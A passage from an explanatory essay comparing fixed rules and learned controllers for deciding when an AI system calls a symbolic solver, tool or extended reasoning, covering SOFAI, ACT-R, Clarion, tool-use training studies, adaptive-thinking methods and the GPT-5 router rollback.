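Fixed rules need no training, and SOFAI-LM worked with several pairs of models without any changes to their weights. Fabiano and colleagues add that with a separate controller, engineers can add or remove solvers without giving each solver information about the others. But somebody has to choose the thresholds, and the 2022 grid rule and Plan-SOFAI each have five numbers to set. Ganapini and colleagues tried many combinations and reported one, which is a kind of training by hand. Arguably, though, tuning five numbers takes far less data than training a network. Some thresholds can also be calculated, like the break-even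 point of 0.78 in the earlier example with a network and a solver.

Another objection is that fixed rules often rely on confidence scores that may be badly calibrated. When Plan-SOFAI reuses a stored plan, its confidence is the similarity between the new problem and the stored one, but similar problems can need very different plans. A learned controller that uses the same score can be misled too, so this objection supports finding better signals more than it supports learning when to switch.

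A checker gives a better signal, but each kind of task needs its own. It is easy to check whether two connected points have the same colour. For the bugs, Khandelwal and colleagues used tests from LeetCode, a website with programming exercises. Nobody has a comparable program for deciding whether a legal argument is convincing or a diagnosis is right. A learned controller also needs information about which answers were right, but only during training, whereas a rule based on a checker needs it for every answer.

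The most serious weakness of a fixed rule is that it adapts only in ways its designer foresaw. SOFAI can learn how much to rely on its fast solver, but it can't learn to skip it. So it will keep running Plansformer for two seconds before it gives an easy problem to a planner that needs a tenth of a second. An engineer who noticed this could write a better fixed rule, such as running Fast Downward for one second first and calling the network only if that fails. But she would have to notice and rewrite the rule again whenever the solvers or the problems changed.

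The systems' designers seem to accept this point. Fabiano and colleagues intended to have Plan-SOFAI tune its own thresholds. Khandelwal and colleagues want future versions of SOFAI-LM to learn which solver to use and how many attempts to allow.

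## Switching by a learned controller

A learned controller could learn to send easy planning problems straight to the planner. Henry Kautz, who drew up the six hybrid designs, thinks the neural network itself should be this controller.

### Kautz's case for putting the network in charge

In *The Third AI Summer* (2022), the published version of his lecture, Kautz wrote that in people "System 1 is ultimately in charge", meaning that fast thinking decides when to start slow thinking. De Neys reached the same conclusion. Kautz would build AI agents the same way. A neural network would choose among actions such as moving forward, picking something up and starting the symbolic solver, and it would learn from rewards when to start the solver. Kautz has kept working in this direction, and the University of Virginia lists his 2025 paper *Tools Are All You Need*.

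The usual objection is that gradients can't pass through a solver, because a tiny change in its input usually leaves the answer the same and occasionally changes it completely. DeepProbLog avoids the problem because its logic program returns probabilities, which change smoothly. Kautz answers that an agent that learns from rewards doesn't need a gradient through the solver. Training only has to make the network more likely to repeat the choices that earned more reward.

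The earlier example of a network and a solver shows how this works. Calling the solver was worth 7.8 points on average, and keeping the network's answer was worth 7.0. Suppose the network calls the solver half the time. With a step size of 1, an average update changes the raw score behind this choice by

0.5 × 0.5 × (7.8 − 7.0) = 0.2

and the probability of a call rises from 50% to 55%. The calculation uses the rewards and the network's own probabilities, and nothing about how the solver works. The drawback is that a reward shows only how well the whole attempt went. DeepProbLog's gradient also shows which digit the network probably misread, so learning from rewards tends to need many more attempts.

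Kautz also predicted that the network would call the solver less often as it learned. Each problem the solver solves can serve as a training example, so the network may learn to solve similar problems alone. Once the network is right 85% of the time, keeping its answer is worth 8.5 points, and the same kind of update makes it call the solver less often.

The analogy with people is the weaker part of the argument, since a machine doesn't have to switch the way people do. But the answer about gradients doesn't depend on the analogy, and developers now train language models to use tools in much this way.

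### Learned priorities in ACT-R

Learned controllers are older than language models, and ACT-R, with its learned priorities for if-then rules, is an early example. In the newer version that Gall and Frühwirth (2014), in *Exchanging Conflict Resolution in an Adaptable Implementation of ACT-R*, describe, a single number, the rule's utility, replaces the separate estimates of success and cost. It changes after each reward:

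U(n) = U(n − 1) + α × (R(n) − U(n − 1))

Here U(n) is the rule's utility after its nth use, and α is the learning rate, which is 0.2 by default according to *Utility Learning* (2020), a set of notes on the ACT-R tutorial. R(n) is the reward minus the number of seconds between choosing the rule and receiving the reward, so slower methods get a smaller R(n) for the same reward.

In the tutorial's example puzzle, a person has to make a stick of a certain length from a supply of sticks in three lengths. They can either start with a short stick and add to it, or start with one that is too long and saw pieces off. Suppose the rules for both strategies begin with a utility of 10, and success brings a reward of 20. The model tries sawing and succeeds after 4 seconds, so R is 20 − 4 = 16 and the utility of sawing becomes 10 + 0.2 × (16 − 10) = 11.2. After a second success it is 12.16. Then sawing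 fails, and after 4 seconds the model gets no reward. R is now 0 − 4 = −4, and the utility drops to 12.16 + 0.2 × (−4 − 12.16) = 8.93. Adding, still at 10, is now the preferred strategy.

ACT-R also adds random noise to the utilities, so it sometimes tries a rule that doesn't look best. Without noise, it would keep choosing adding until failures lowered that rule's utility below 8.93, however good sawing might be on the remaining puzzles.

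According to Laird, a reward updates every rule the model has used since the last reward. This lets the model learn about early choices that help only later, but it also rewards useless rules that were used in a successful attempt. The designer still decides which distinctions the model can learn. The model cannot learn to saw only when the long stick is close to the target unless somebody has written a rule with that condition.

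### Clarion's two levels

Clarion, Ron Sun's cognitive architecture, has a neural network at its lower level and explicit rules at its upper level. *Cognitive algorithms and systems of episodic memory, semantic memory and their learnings* (2026) describes how each level learns. The network gradually learns Q-values through trial and error. These values estimate how much reward each action will bring in a given situation. When an action chosen by the network succeeds, Clarion writes a rule that recommends the same action in the same situation, so a rule can appear after a single success. Rules or instructions can also train the network.

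In *A Bottom-Up Model of Skill Learning*, Sun, Merrill and Peterson (1998) tested an early version on steering through a simulated minefield and found that it resembled human learners in several respects. People often learn such skills before they can explain them, which fits a design that derives rules from practice.

In every situation, Clarion's neural network and its rules both propose actions. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* explains that a further step then combines the two levels to determine what Clarion does. In one version, Clarion picks a level at random, with probabilities that depend on how often each has succeeded. If the network has succeeded 90% of the time and the rules 60%, Clarion picks the network with probability 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6. As the rules improve, Clarion picks them more often.

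If those success rates hold, this method succeeds 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 78% of the time, which is worse than always using the network. An engineer would probably prefer to use the better level most of the time and try the other occasionally. But Sun aims to model people, who often divide their choices in proportion to past success. Clarion also saves no computation by switching, since both levels always run and the controller learns only which level to rely on, not whether slow thinking is worth starting.

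### Training language models to call tools

*Tool-Augmented Reasoning* describes an early method, Toolformer (2023), which taught a language model when to use a tool by finding which calls would have helped it predict text. A program inserts possible tool calls into ordinary text, runs them, and measures the model's prediction error with and without each result. It keeps only the calls that lower the error enough, and the model trains on the text that contains them.

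Suppose the training text contains the sentence "The 48 boxes held 24 eggs each, or 1,152 in all," and the model gives "1,152" a probability of 0.1 by itself and 0.9 when given a calculator's result. Its error, −log P, falls from 2.30 to 0.11, so the call stays in the training text. The program would discard a calculator call before the word "eggs" because it would not help. Nobody has to label anything, but the method measures only whether a call helps the model predict the text that follows, which may not be what a user needs.

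Developers now also use reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did with o3. The model attempts a problem several times, with and without tools, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The computer scientist Stefan Szeider told a summer school that by 2026 developers trained all major language models to call outside functions, with the model deciding "if and when" to call them.

When training rewards only the final answer, a model is not penalised for needless tool calls as long as the answer is right. *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026) tested a reward that favours calls whose results the answer needs. In its models, which work with images and text, calls that fetched the same evidence again fell from 13.5% of all calls to 1.0%. Choosing the wrong tool remained the most common mistake, so the models had learned more about whether to call a tool than about which one to choose.

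### Needless and missed calls

Researchers need to find out what a model can do alone before they can count needless tool calls. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, gave four small models 4,000 arithmetic problems and 817 factual questions, ten times each, without tools. They classed a tool as unnecessary for a question if the model answered correctly all ten times, and as necessary otherwise. Then they offered the models a calculator for the arithmetic and a search tool for the facts.

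| Model | Arithmetic: needless calls | Arithmetic: missed calls | Facts: needless calls | Facts: missed calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 38.2% | 3.5% | 13.2% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.0% | 14.5% | 23.1% | 18.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.4% | 30.1% | 14.9% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.0% | 39.0% | 12.7% | 20.1% |

The percentages are shares of all the questions. Llama-3.2-3B failed to use the calculator on three quarters of the problems for which it needed it. Qwen3-8B overused the calculator in arithmetic, but on factual questions it more often failed to use a tool it needed than used one it didn't need. An engineer therefore couldn't correct Qwen3-8B by telling it to use tools less in general.

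The strict definition makes the missed calls look somewhat worse than they were, because a model counts as needing the calculator even on a problem it gets right nine times out of ten without it.

Larger models also make unnecessary tool calls. In Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 tasks easy enough to solve without tools, such as naming the capital of France. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) examined questions to which none of the available tools was relevant. The best models still called one 19.8% of the time on average, and the error rate among open-source models rose to 37.5%.

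Cheng and colleagues and Sun and colleagues then both trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to predict, before the model began to answer, whether it would need a tool. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the probes built by Sun and colleagues ranked them correctly 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. Cheng and colleagues also found a usable signal for arithmetic, though a weaker one for facts. They traced most of the needless and missed calls to this signal having too little influence on whether the model called a tool.

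### Answering at once or reasoning at length

A reasoning model without tools has a similar choice between answering immediately and first writing out thousands of words of reasoning. Some models learn to make this choice, while others leave it to the user. *AdaThinking-E* (2026) gives the example of Llama-Nemotron, which switches when the prompt contains the words "reasoning on" or "reasoning off".

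*AdaptThink* (2025) describes a method that uses reinforcement learning to teach a model when to reason before answering. Roughly, a correct answer earns 1 point, and any attempt that skips reasoning earns a small bonus. Suppose the bonus is 0.05. If the model gets 93% of easy problems right without reasoning and 96% with it, skipping earns an average of 0.98 points and reasoning 0.96, so the model learns to skip. On hard problems, where the rates are 40% and 75%, skipping earns only 0.45 and the model learns to reason. The bonus plays the same role as C/V, the term that counts against using the solver in the earlier formula for when to switch.

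The model has to try both options before it can learn to choose between them. *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason* (2026) prepares a model by training it on samples of correct short and long answers. This training continues only while the model's accuracy stays close to its starting level, and one round was usually enough. *AdaThinking-E* instead includes the uncertainty of the choice in the reward. It criticises other methods for imposing the trainer's preferences on the model, but its uncertainty term also reflects its designer's preferences.

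Models trained in such ways respond to difficulty. The model in *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026) skipped the reasoning on up to 77.6% of the problems in MATH-500, a fairly easy set, and reasoned more often on the harder AIME contest problems. It was more accurate when it skipped than when it reasoned, but it skipped mostly on the easier problems, where any method does better. A comparison with the original model is more useful. The trained model did better at every level of difficulty than the original did when it always reasoned or always skipped.

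But a fixed threshold can produce the same pattern. *Think or Not?* (2025) used a confidence-based gate to decide when a model should reason. One model, QwQ-32B, reasoned on 86.7% of AIME problems but only 0.9% of a set of common-sense questions. Reasoning more on harder problems therefore doesn't show that the switch was learned.

All of these experiments compare two ways of using one neural network, so they are evidence about control but not about whether intelligence needs a symbolic part.

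### The GPT-5 router

The best-known learned controller of this kind was the router in ChatGPT when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025. The router was a separate program that sent each question to either a fast model or a reasoning model. OpenAI said it trained the router on signals such as when users switched models themselves, which answers they preferred and whether answers were correct.

Fortune (2025) reported that users complained after the launch, and that OpenAI had to fix faulty routing and bring back an older model. Anand Chowdhary, who co-founded a sales software company, told the magazine that it "feels like magic" when routing works and "feels broken" when it doesn't.

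On 11 December 2025 OpenAI removed the router for people on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan, Go. These users then got the fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, unless they picked a reasoning model themselves. According to *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), the router had raised the share of free users who used reasoning models from under 1% to 7% in four months, but the number of daily ChatGPT users fell because people disliked waiting. Subscribers to the more expensive Plus and Pro plans kept the router. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reported that a newer fast model, GPT-5.5 Instant, became ChatGPT's default in May 2026.

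The rollback was a commercial defeat for a learned controller, but it is not clear evidence that the controller chose badly. Nobody has published figures for how often the questions it sent to the reasoning model needed reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* argued that people wrongly assume faster is better and that OpenAI should have educated them instead of rolling the router back. Money probably mattered too, as the title of Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* suggests. A router trained mainly to improve answers will call the slow model too often for people who value their time highly. OpenAI could have corrected this mistake in the training goal by lowering an answer's score for each second of waiting. It chose a fixed default with a manual switch, which is simpler and easier for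 users to predict.

### Learned choices against fixed rules

The simplest fixed rules for a tool are to use it always or never. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared both rules with language models' own choices about when to use a tool. In one task, the models described 500 people, places and other things that had come up in real conversations, with or without a web search. Another language model rated how factual the answers were on a scale from 0 to 1.

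| Model | Never search | Always search | Model's own choice (share searched) | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 (95%) | 0.87 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 |
| Mistral3.1-24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.85 |
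| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 |

No model did better by choosing when to search than by always searching, and the three that did equally well searched for nearly everything. The argument for letting a model choose is therefore that it makes fewer searches. Qwen3-30B-A3B made 44% fewer and scored only 0.01 lower, but Mistral3.1-24B never searched and scored 0.13 lower.

The last column suggests that a better controller could gain a lot. When GPT-OSS-120B already did well alone, searching made its answer worse in 32% of cases. But the hindsight figures come from comparing two finished answers and keeping the better one, and part of that gain is luck. If two answers each had an independent 50% chance of being right, picking the better one afterwards would be right 75% of the time, which no controller could achieve in advance.

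Sun and colleagues come closest to directly testing a learned choice against a fixed threshold. Their probe estimates the probability p that a task needs a tool. If p is below a threshold τ, ordinary code begins the model's reply with a statement that it can solve the task without a tool. Otherwise, the code begins the reply with a statement that it needs one. The model then continues the reply. Under this rule, raising τ reduces the number of tool calls, although the paper states the reverse.

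They compared this with several alternatives on 2,250 tasks in arithmetic, factual knowledge and following procedures. These are averages over six models, relative to letting the model choose with no special instructions:

| Method | Change in accuracy | Change in calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to use tools only if necessary | −1.0 points | −0.06 |
| Instruction that tools are expensive | −8.4 points | −0.46 |
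| Same instruction, with reasoning about the need first | −19.7 points | −1.00 |
| Probe with a threshold of 0.5 | −1.7 points | −0.48 |

The threshold reduced calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. If a right answer is worth 10 units, the system loses 0.17 units per task and saves 0.48 calls, so the threshold is worthwhile if a call costs more than about 0.35 units. With a free calculator, it is better to let the model choose when to call.

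They also tried to train the models to make the choice themselves, first with 900 examples and then with 6,000, but this did not reliably reduce the number of calls. In this test, a cut-off that a person could set and change worked better than a choice made inside the network. That cut-off was applied to a number from a trained probe, so the result favours learning the signal and fixing the decision, at least for these open models, which were already behind the best ones when the study appeared. It is still hard to find a comparison in which a learned and a fixed switch use the same signal and choose between the same two methods.

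### Where learned control goes wrong

A learned controller's main advantage is that it can pick up distinctions nobody wrote down. The probes learned to separate tasks as different as multiplication, historical dates and tracing a computer program, without a designer listing the features that make each one hard. The controller's disadvantages come from what it was trained on.

A learned controller may meet problems unlike those in its training. *AdaptThink* found that models trained only on mathematics also chose well on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects. The probes also transferred to new tasks, but only within the same broad category, such as from one kind of factual question to another. If, as Kautz predicts, a network calls its solver less as it improves, it also gets less experience of when the solver is better. When the problems change, it may keep answering by itself, like the overtrained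 rats that kept pressing the lever.

Any controller that relies on confidence suffers when that confidence is poorly calibrated, and training doesn't automatically fix the problem. Wu and colleagues asked models whether they needed help. The answers didn't match the models' real needs, and in several models they didn't match the tool calls either. They also found it much easier to predict whether a model would fail alone than whether a tool would help. On GSM-Hard, a set of word problems with large numbers, Mistral3.1-24B scored 0.51 when it chose for itself and used the calculator 5% of the time. When a small network trained to predict need made the choice, it sent 43% of the problems to the calculator, and the score fell to 0.43. The model evidently found those problems hard, and it also had trouble using the calculator on them.

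The reward can also train the model to make the wrong trade-off. In the example with a bonus of 0.05, the model gives up three points of accuracy on easy problems to save time, which is sensible for a homework question but not what a hospital calculating doses would want. Training fixes how much weight the model gives to saving time, and a user with different priorities can't easily change it. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) surveys methods that adjust such penalties during training to move the boundary between short and long answers, but somebody still has to choose the boundary. If the threshold is outside the model, an engineer can change it quickly.

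Learned decisions are also hard to inspect. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who studies routing, told Fortune that he believed GPT-5's router sometimes sent parts of one question to different models but couldn't confirm it. Asking a model to explain its decision doesn't help much. When Sun and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B to reason about whether it needed a tool before acting, its accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%. It often wrote that it would call a tool but never produced a valid call. A probe gives a better view because it turns the hidden signal into a number that people can log and compare with results, though it doesn't show why the number is high.

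### Learned choices within fixed limits

In many of these problems, a learned controller should make the ordinary decisions and fixed rules should limit the damage from its mistakes. For the warehouse robot, a learned controller predicts whether to start with the network or with A*, and a fixed collision check tests every route from the network. If the controller wrongly tries the network on an empty floor, the robot loses half a unit of time on average but doesn't hit a shelf.

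Something other than the model has to enforce such limits. Wu and colleagues found that models told to stay within a certain number of tool calls frequently exceeded it. The Llama models didn't fully follow the opening sentences meant to steer them, and Sun and colleagues regained control only when they forced the reply into the format of a direct answer or a tool call. Ordinary code can enforce a limit of ten calls by blocking the eleventh, whether or not the model follows its instructions.

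When calls are limited, a learned controller can help decide which questions get them. In the search task, Wu and colleagues allowed calls on 40% of the questions and let their small network pick those with the greatest predicted need. For the four models that would otherwise have used the whole allowance, this raised scores by 0.02 to 0.04 compared with allowing each model's own calls until the allowance ran out. The comparison favors the small network because it could rank all 500 questions before any calls were made, whereas an assistant that answers questions as they arrive doesn't know what will come next.

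A fixed limit on tool calls can help even if the calls within it aren't chosen cleverly. Llama3.2-3B used the calculator on 97% of the GSM-Hard problems and got only 2% right, because it handled the tool so badly. Capping calls at 20% of the problems raised its score to 14%. But the same cap on web searches lowered its score from 0.70 to 0.61, so whoever sets the limit still needs to know which tools the model can use well.
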